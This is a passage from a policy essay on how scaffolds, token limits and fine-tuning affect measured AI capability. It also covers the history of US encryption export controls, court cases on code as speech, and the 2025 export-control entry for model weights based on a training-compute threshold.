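| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
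| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. The two software tests already had large limits, so there was less left to gain. The clearest exception is HealthBench, where using about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work and correct mistakes.

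Cybersecurity is one of those areas. In March 2026 the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit an average run cost about $10, so fifty runs would cost around $500. For comparison, Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million.

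The limit also affects forecasts. The institute's doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests that allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Its later article *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the length of task one model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. With the higher limit, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. None of the models the institute tested could complete its 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In the institute's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit of 100 million.

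Experiments that change the scaffold give less consistent results. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 23.2% on a software repair test with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports an average score of 68.6% with a minimal scaffold and 81.1% when a second copy of the model supervised the first. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace in which switching among three scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

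But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds across seven models and found that none was consistently best. On its larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds on the same model were within five points. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had a completion rate about eight percentage points higher with the best of seven scaffolds than with the worst. Switching between competent scaffolds may therefore matter fairly little for a recent model, but a poor scaffold or a tight token limit can still hide a lot of what the model can do.

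Some differences in scores come from how models are tested rather than from their ability. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models under 26 combinations of prompt format and scoring method, and four models each came first under at least one combination.

### Further training

Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so a regulator could in principle treat the result as a new model and require another test. A scaffold doesn't change the weights, so a regulator who inspects them can't tell how well the model will perform in somebody else's software.

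The two categories are connected, because developers can train a model to do alone what it previously did only with help. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and training then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). DeepMind repeated this until progress stopped. The finished system had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and the same network had a rating of 3,055 without it, which is still professional level.

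Even after training, a network's strength can therefore depend heavily on a program outside its weights, although training can move some of that strength into them. *Harness-Zero* did something similar with language models, training them to keep the gains from a better scaffold when they ran in a minimal one.

### Whether the weights or the whole system has the capability

These results could mean that the weights set a model's potential and everything else only draws it out. No scaffold would get useful work from a model with random weights. There is also evidence from changing the model while keeping the scaffold the same. The survey of software repair reports that a single scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.6 in the same test. The AI Security Institute also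 found that older models gained less from large token limits in the same type of scaffold.

Kim and colleagues tested this reading directly. A better scaffold that only draws out existing ability should mostly raise the success rate on tasks the model already solved in some attempts, while one that adds ability should let the model solve tasks it had always failed. In a test of predicting criminal charges from the facts of 100 cases, the model GPT-OSS-20B got 53 cases right at least once in 64 attempts with a basic scaffold. With an improved scaffold, it solved 49 of these and 7 others. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, and 21 of those points came from cases it had solved at least once with the basic scaffold.

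This mostly supports the idea of a fixed potential, but there were exceptions. On hard tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%. Successes on the *Blow Out* question rose from 0 to 122. In both tests the scaffold could help the model obtain information it lacked. But for the hardest of the search questions, none of the 40 scaffolds from one round of optimisation let Qwen3-8B match a model with four times as many weights.

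On the other reading, capability belongs to the whole system. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that the capability of an AI agent "resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". The best evidence is that a good scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. In the test on criminal charges, GPT-OSS-20B with the improved scaffold beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the basic one by 16 points on single attempts, but fell behind by 4 points after 64 attempts. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of models and scaffolds, found that the models' ranking changed with the task and the scaffold, and concluded that evaluators should assess the model and scaffold together.

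Researchers also disagree about which models benefit most. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often gained more, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found weaker models harder to improve in this way. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models gained less on software repairs but more on open-ended programming.

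In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor made the related argument that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for example in email filters. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to help only by refusing to write emails. They allowed some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with much of this but argued that a blanket rule is unhelpful because some safety measures work best at the level of the model.

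The argument applies only partly to capability. An email's harmfulness depends on the sender's purpose, which the model may have no way to determine, but a tester can discover, without knowing who will use the model, whether it can write a convincing email. Narayanan and Kapoor give a strong reason to control uses, but they do not show that the ability to write the email lies outside the weights.

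A capability has no fixed level until somebody states the conditions, as the system reading holds, but some parts of the system are harder to replace than others. In the survey of software repair, a minimal scaffold performed almost as well as a full-featured one with recent Claude models, and a competent programmer can write a minimal scaffold. Replacing the weights takes another training run or somebody else's model. A control on weights can therefore still deny people the part they are least able to make themselves, even though the weights alone do not determine how well the system performs.

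### What a test can justify

A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because of a weak prompt, a poor scaffold or too few tokens. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends reporting scores at several token limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the test has not reached the model's maximum. If the score levels off, that is better evidence of a limit, but only for the methods the testers tried.

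A model that passes a safety test today may also do more tomorrow without any change to its weights, because people invent better scaffolds and the price of tokens falls. Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best methods available and add a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches a concerning level of capability. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts. A buffer matters more for an open-weight model, because the provider of a hosted model can tighten access later, whereas a decision to publish weights has to allow for methods not yet invented.

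Ord considers what happens if most future progress comes from running models for longer. Stealing weights would be less attractive to a company that wanted to serve millions of customers, because it would still have to pay the running costs. Published weights would also matter somewhat less. But this offers little protection against someone who needs a model for only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons. That person can spend a lot on each task, and more models become good enough for the purpose.

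The same shift weakens rules that use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Ord cites an estimate that running a model with ten times the computation can help as much as training it with 3 to 10 times the compute. At that rate, running it with 10,000 times the computation would be equivalent to using 81 to 10,000 times the training compute. In Ord's own example, which is within this range, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation might match one trained with 10^27. In practice the gains often level off before that point, and Ord does not recommend abandoning training-compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and would base the rules on the firms that develop the models.

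Ordinary programs also do more with more computing power, as opponents of distinct controls can fairly point out. A program that guesses passwords becomes more dangerous on a faster computer without any change to its code. But anyone who knows how many guesses it makes per second can calculate how long it will take to try every password of a given length. The institute had to run tests to find that each doubling of a language model's token limit added about the same number of percentage points, and it could not predict where the improvement would stop.

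## Encryption software and the precedent for controlling code by what it does

Long before language models existed, the United States controlled one kind of ordinary software, encryption, because of what it does. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 US law classed most encryption programs as munitions, and exporting one required a licence from the State Department. By the end of 2000 the government had given up most of these controls, after years of pressure from industry and lawsuits by academics who wanted to publish their code.

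### Encryption as a munition

An encryption program combines a message with a key, which is a string of ones and zeros, using a fixed mathematical procedure. Someone who intercepts the scrambled message can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys give better protection. The times below are for a computer that tries a billion keys per second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
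|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

A badly designed encryption procedure can be weaker than its key length suggests, but the key length sets an upper limit on its strength. Officials could therefore use a single number, read from the design, to limit what the software could do. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is training compute, which predicts ability much less well.

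The US government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption because its agencies intercepted foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, virtually all encryption was originally on the US Munitions List, under the same statute as weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the intercepting, advised on export licences. The State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, which the NSA could presumably break.

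In November 1996 President Bill Clinton arranged to move control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department under the Export Administration Regulations. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), explained that the government had to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey. It therefore barred officials from treating the software as "technology", the regulations' category for information. The order settled this classification for encryption software, but lawyers can still argue about whether a model's weights are software or technology.

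Clinton also set aside the usual rules on foreign availability, under which officials consider whether foreigners can already get a comparable product elsewhere. He determined that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not examine the facts without exposing secrets. This approach is close to the opposite of a marginal-risk test, which measures only the harm a product adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible.

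### How the controls came apart

The government first offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they built in key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected. The computer industry also argued that foreign companies already sold strong encryption, that making separate versions for the domestic and foreign markets was impractical, and that growing online commerce would increase demand. Under this pressure, the government relaxed the export controls in stages.

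| Date | What companies and programmers could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Commercial products with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker agreed to develop key recovery within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit products after one review, with no promise of key recovery |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length to non-government users, usually after a review, and freely usable source code on notice |
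| October 2000 | Free object code as well |

Bans on exports to embargoed countries remained in place throughout.

The rules for published source code changed most in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took account of open-source software. Programmers could post encryption source code on a public website without review if they emailed the government the address and nobody owed royalties on products built with the code. Posting did not count as knowingly exporting to an embargoed country, even though people there could download the file.

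In 2011 the bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, removed published object code from the regulations if the matching source code met the conditions for release. Its reason, quoted by the trade compliance company Visual Compliance, was that anyone can download published software without restriction. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that the bureau later dropped the email notice for most published source code that uses standard methods. A smaller set of controls remains, and the February 2025 version of the bureau's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still cites Clinton's order.

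### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

While the government was relaxing the rules, academics were challenging them in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These turn an input into a number from which it is very hard to recover the input. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program that turns a hash function into an encryption system. Two people who share a secret key can put it through the same hash function and get the same stream of numbers. The sender uses these numbers to scramble the message one character at a time, and the receiver uses them to unscramble it.

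Bernstein wanted to publish the source code, instructions in English that translated it line by line, and a paper on the method. The State Department told him that all three needed a licence, though it later exempted the paper. He also had to register as an arms dealer, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented him.

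In May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority concluded that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to explain methods to each other precisely, and the majority compared this with the way mathematicians use equations.

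The government replied that it was controlling only what the code did. The NSA had recommended controlling the code "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas it contained. The majority answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until somebody compiles it. They also rejected the argument that code loses protection as speech because it has a practical function. They pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license speech.

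The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. US courts accept such restraints only if the rules strictly limit the officials' power. Here, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The panel struck the rules down for these defects. It did not decide that the government could never control encryption source code, and it expressly gave no opinion on object code.

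Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, compared source code to a building tool and argued that most people who export it want to encrypt messages, not discuss cryptography. A programmer needs only a few keystrokes to turn finished source code into a working program, so the majority's distinction between the two is weaker than it sounds. Snuffle suited Bernstein's case unusually well because the version he submitted lacked the hash function, so a reader could learn the idea from it but could not encrypt anything with it as it stood.

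The ruling has no legal force today. In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and the court withdrew the panel's opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the case went back to the panel in January 2000 because of the new rules, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein the next month that he could post his code.

### Junger and the weighing of function

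Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said an electronic version would need a licence if it included controlled software.

A district court ruled against Junger because it thought the function of source code outweighed its expressive side. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges considered function at a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to prove that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct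 and material way". The rules had changed that January, so the judges sent the case back to the district court without weighing those reasons themselves.

*Junger* therefore leaves the government more room to control code than people often suppose. If the government can show that a program is dangerous and that a control would help, it may win even though the program is speech. It did so in 2001, when another federal appeals court accepted that code for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. The judges in *Junger* described a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, which is the most demanding. Gomes therefore overstates the cases in writing that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and applied strict scrutiny to restraints on its publication.

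A third plaintiff, Philip Karn, lost at first. The State Department let him export a book of encryption source code but not a diskette with the same code. A district court upheld the decision. Karn argued that the algorithms were already available abroad, but the court treated this as a foreign policy dispute and would not interfere.

### Intrusion software

The next attempt to control software by function concerned hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 41 countries that coordinate their lists of controlled arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members agreed to control systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that this term meant the spyware people call "state trojans" or "lawful malware".

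The US version appeared in May 2015 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. The law firm Pillsbury noted in *Strict Controls Proposed on the Export of Cybersecurity Items* that the bureau acknowledged the rule would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. Researchers feared they would need a licence to describe a flaw to a foreign colleague or to the foreign company that had to fix it. Privacy International found that the proposal lacked clear protection for research.

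The bureau did not adopt the proposal. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology for intrusion software. In October 2021 the bureau issued a narrower rule with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports. The rule still restricts exports to many foreign governments, and the exception does not apply if the exporter knows that somebody will use the item to break into systems without permission.

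The first version of the rule failed because attackers and defenders need the same tools, so describing what a tool does could not separate the two groups. The narrower rule also depends on who receives the tool and why. Claude Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty, because a description of what it does would not separate attackers from defenders either.

The rule also requires that somebody specially designed or modified the software for the purpose, as with an encryption program. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so a lawyer could argue that its weights fall outside the definition, even though the model writes exploits better than many tools made for the job. Controlling software by what it does is an old idea, but the older controls cover functions that a designer intended.

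### Whether weights are speech

In 2024 NTIA asked the public for comments on open-weight models. A comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla warned that courts might find export controls on publishing weights restrict speech and unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. It cited the cases on source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

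In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered the comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology. He argues that the cases protect source code because people use it to exchange ideas. In his view, nobody exchanges ideas by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and people distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them.

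Rozenshtein argues that model weights are not speech merely because a researcher can learn a great deal from them. He borrows the argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* with the example of a padlock. Handing somebody a new padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech, because by the same reasoning almost every object would be speech about itself.

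Rozenshtein allows two main exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against regulation is expression, though the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message. A restriction that stopped people from using a model at all could also violate their own rights, much as a ban on a video game would. He thinks the second exception seldom matters for weights, because most people use hosted models and don't need the file.

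An essay in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a claim to be pure speech, and to receive the strongest protection, because they model expressive activity. This seems to confuse a tool with its product, since a printing press produces speech but is not itself speech. But a government that licensed presses would still restrict what people could print, so Rozenshtein's exception for users may become more important than he suggests if people rely on open-weight models to write. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It denies that a model's outputs are normally messages from one person to another, but does not claim that weights are entirely outside the First Amendment.

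In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Based on *Bernstein*, those protections might be published criteria for refusing a licence, a firm deadline and a prompt appeal to a court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly expect courts to accept a government approval system for models if it has proper procedures, even if models count as speech.

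Such protections would place a fairly small burden on a government and would keep the whole system from depending on a question no court has settled. Current practice falls short of them. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the Trump administration had not published the framework behind its new "de facto" licensing of models. Without access to that framework, a developer cannot easily challenge a refusal.

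### Weights compared with object code

Much of the case against protecting weights as speech depends on a comparison with object code, which people can hardly read either, but there is little precedent on object code. The Ninth Circuit gave no view on whether object code is speech because Bernstein's case did not involve any, although Mark and Scher write that the court said it is not. The lower court had held that object code was protected.

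Models also differ from encryption software in that their weights have no readable source. A programmer who may not publish object code can still publish the source, which gives readers everything they would want, but researchers have no full substitute for restricted weights.

Researchers also study weights in a way that few people study object code. Bernstein won partly because cryptographers testified about how they used source code and the government offered no evidence to rebut their testimony. Interpretability researchers could now testify that they share weights, examine them and publish what they find. Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that even a skilled engineer could not understand the weights of a small trained model by looking at them. The 2026 experiments in which language models interpreted and edited small networks weaken that claim, but they do not make a large model's weights a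 language that people use to write to each other.

Rozenshtein's conclusion is therefore probably right for the ordinary release of a large model, although the argument that nobody can read weights will weaken if interpretability improves. Better interpretability will affect Kerr's padlock analogy less, because being able to analyse an object does not make it a message.

If courts protect a language model's source code as speech but not its weights, the government could still control nearly all of the model's capability, because the source code does nothing useful without the weights. The same division would have defeated most of the purpose of encryption controls, because anyone with the source code could compile a working program. Constitutional law may therefore be a smaller obstacle to controls on weights than it was to controls on encryption.

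### Whether the reasons for giving up apply to models

The encryption controls support the view that existing tools are enough. Congress did not need to pass a new kind of law to control software by what it does, and the Commerce Department already has the lists, licences and staff. The courts objected to the licensing procedure and to the burden on published ideas, but did not rule out controls based on function.

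Foreign availability undermined the encryption controls and could also undermine controls on models, but the most advanced models will not necessarily be available abroad. Strong encryption was cheap to develop. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages, which anybody abroad could have typed in by hand. At a thousand numbers per page, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3's larger version would fill 70 million pages. Somebody who reads a paper about a leading model still has to pay for an expensive training run to reproduce it.

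A company that sold encryption had to hand over the program, so a ban on exporting it was also a ban on selling it abroad. The provider of a hosted model can sell access while keeping the weights, so a control on weights alone costs it little. A control on foreign access would bring back much of the conflict with industry over encryption.

The judges in Bernstein observed that encryption helps ordinary people protect their privacy and their credit card numbers, and open-weight models also offer some privacy. But wider use of encryption mostly made it harder for governments to read messages, while a model that writes exploits can directly help somebody attack a hospital's computers. A government therefore has a stronger reason to control such a model than it had to control encryption in the 1990s, if it can show that the model adds to what attackers can already do.

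The high cost of developing a model helps a control work only until someone else pays to develop a comparable one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if open models can nearly match the leading ones within a few quarters, parts of the market are becoming commodities, and that governments should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. Once weights are public, they are in much the same position as encryption source code was in 2000. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A control on unpublished weights might therefore delay the spread of an ability by months. That delay could be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software, but it is much less than officials were trying to achieve in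 1996.

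## The 2025 US export control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US government added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of the largest models. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which concerned the chips that developers use to train models. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. But to write it, officials had to decide how export law should classify weights and how to identify the dangerous ones without testing any model.

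### What the entry covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The law firm Covington quotes the definition of parameters as "any value learned during training (e.g., network weights, biases, etc.)". In the program that computes AND or OR, this definition would include b as well as w1 and w2. Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that they include later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the data. According to Gomes, the threshold was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, so the bureau was mainly preparing for models that did not yet exist.

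A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. Its chance of getting one depended on where the recipient, or the recipient's parent company, had its headquarters.

| Headquarters | Licence applications | Exception to the licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 listed partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Officials would normally approve | Yes, for secure storage anywhere except Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
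| Most other countries, including Israel and Singapore | Officials would normally refuse | None |
| Macau, China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | Officials would normally refuse | None |

Under the rule, an American company could have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in Singapore without a licence, but officials would probably have refused to let it give the same weights to a Singaporean company. The Singaporean company could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on access to hosted models.

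AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, includes the conditions for storing model weights securely. Some were ordinary precautions, such as guards and staff vetting, but others suited weights in particular. A company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could use it only for a narrow service, such as answering users' questions.

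This precaution works because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a thief would need six months to copy it at 127 kilobytes per second. At the same speed, a 100-megabyte program would take 13 minutes. Weights therefore allow one kind of protection that would be useless for most software.

The rule also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies had trained on chips subject to US export rules. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) estimated that few closed models anywhere would fall outside this claim. The law firm was also unsure whether foreign developers would learn of the claim or accept it.

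### The bureau's reasons

In its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. These warnings were mostly forecasts, based on assessments by intelligence and homeland security officials of what AI might make possible. Fifteen months later, Claude Mythos Preview confirmed the forecast about cyberattacks, at least in tests.

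The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for every destination because it worried that weights would be diverted through third countries. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and the bureau considered the risk greater for weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for Project Glasswing.

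The bureau had to weigh this against the benefits of foreign use and the interests of American developers, who might need data centres abroad to serve their customers. It therefore did not restrict hosted access, and it allowed secure storage of weights in most countries.

### Weights as technology

The bureau classified weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 as technology, the category that includes blueprints and formulae, rather than as software. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while software has the letter D. The rule describes entries such as 4D001 and 4D090 as "software" and 4E001 as "technology". It also let companies ask the bureau to confirm "that technology is not controlled under ECCN 4E091".

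Yet the same rule describes AI models as "software programs". The two statements are compatible if a model consists of a program and its weights and only the weights need a control. The bureau explained that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and that competitors can reverse-engineer these more easily than they can train new weights. This explanation officially supports the claim that a model's capabilities lie mainly in its weights. The rule also reverses the approach of President Clinton's 1996 order, which barred officials from treating encryption software as technology.

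US law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule does not cover object code, so a laboratory in California could have shared weights freely with its foreign staff if the bureau had classed them as object code. Because the bureau classed weights as technology, it had to write an exemption for permanent, regular employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 listed partners.

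Weights are an unusual kind of technology, though, because the category usually covers know-how about some other controlled item. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined how ordinary export lists apply to AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers unlisted software only if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and covers technology only if it is "required" for an item to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann concludes that a trained model could count as either software or technology, and that governments have not made clear how they apply the tests.

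Basic learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test because they have many uses. A trained model is more likely to meet it if someone selected and labelled the training data for a military purpose. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes a military purpose easier to establish.

These tests work fairly well for a model that a manufacturer has trained to recognise targets for a missile, but badly for a general-purpose model like Mythos Preview, which nobody specially designed for attacks. The bureau avoided the problem by listing weights directly and using training compute to decide which to control. But its entry would probably have missed the missile model, since training a model for such a narrow task should take far fewer than 10^26 operations. A government worried about both kinds of model would need both kinds of rule.

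Brockmann suggests extending the present system with clearer guidance on the existing tests, new list entries for particular sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and wider controls on military uses. Brockmann also warns that controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Even a well-drafted list is hard to enforce, because people almost always send models electronically and customs officers never see them. Authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, as they do for other software.

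### Published weights and models built from them

The entry did not cover weights that their developer had published, in keeping with the Export Administration Regulations' general exclusion of published software and technology. It seems strange that a company could post its weights online for anyone, including people in China, but needed a licence, which officials would normally have refused, to send them privately to a single customer in India.

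Gomes argues that such exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". That is fair if the control was meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading by any route, because it did not prevent developers from publishing dangerous models. But companies that make their money by selling access to a model rarely want to give its weights away. For them, theft and careless storage were more likely dangers, and the security conditions addressed both.

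The bureau also excluded closed models that were no more advanced than what people could already download. A model qualified if it was trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model on a combination of widely used tests. If that number was 2×10^26, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations without a licence, even though it was over the general threshold. The effective threshold would rise as open models improved. This is close to a marginal-risk test and the opposite of Clinton's decision to disregard whether encryption was available abroad.

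The wording was flawed because it compared training operations rather than abilities. A developer might train a model as good as the best closed ones with only 5×10^25 operations and publish its weights. Read literally, the rule would still have controlled a closed model that was no better but took 1.5×10^26 operations to train, even though anyone could download the open one. Covington and Gibson Dunn summarise the exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one. That is probably what the bureau meant, but a company classifying its model would have had to decide which reading to follow.

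The rule also made an allowance for companies that trained an open model further and kept the result private. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control applied only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5×10^25 operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. Perkins Coie, another law firm, gives the same figures.

For example, if the strongest open model had used 2×10^26 operations, 25% of that would be 5×10^25. This is higher than 2.5×10^25, so it sets the limit. A company that started from that model could train it with up to 5×10^25 more operations before the control applied to its version. That would bring the total to 2.5×10^26, two and a half times the general threshold.

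The 25% allowance permitted very large changes to a model. The fine-tuning that changed Dolphin's answers about Taiwan took about 0.03% of the original training time. A company could teach an open model a dangerous skill and stay far below the limit, because the limit applied to the amount of further training, not its content.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

According to Gibson Dunn, the bureau had determined that training compute was "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before testing the model, and even before training begins. The calculation multiplies the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the training time. For instance, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days,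 perform

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. A developer planning this training run would know in advance that it might need a licence. A weak prompt or a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is, but neither affects this number.

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Developers can get different results from the same amount of computation, depending on their data and methods, and they can improve a finished model without retraining it. They can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The definition of operations does not clearly include the computation used to train the model being copied, so a small distilled model could be quite capable but remain well below the threshold.

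A fixed number also goes out of date, because the same performance keeps getting cheaper. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price of using a model with a given test score may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

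These figures measure the cost of using models, which also falls when chips improve or companies cut their prices. They therefore cannot show how fast the required training compute is falling, but they make it very unlikely that it is constant. If it falls only threefold a year, a developer in January 2027 could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 by using about 1.1×10^25 operations, a ninth of the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues more generally that gains in training efficiency could make such thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

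A government would therefore have to keep lowering the computation threshold to control the same abilities. But the leading developers use more computation every year, so a government that wanted to control only the most advanced models would have to keep raising it. Gibson Dunn expected the bureau to raise the threshold, and the exclusion for models no better than published ones had much the same effect as raising it. The bureau chose to focus on the most advanced models, where it thought the risks might be most acute.

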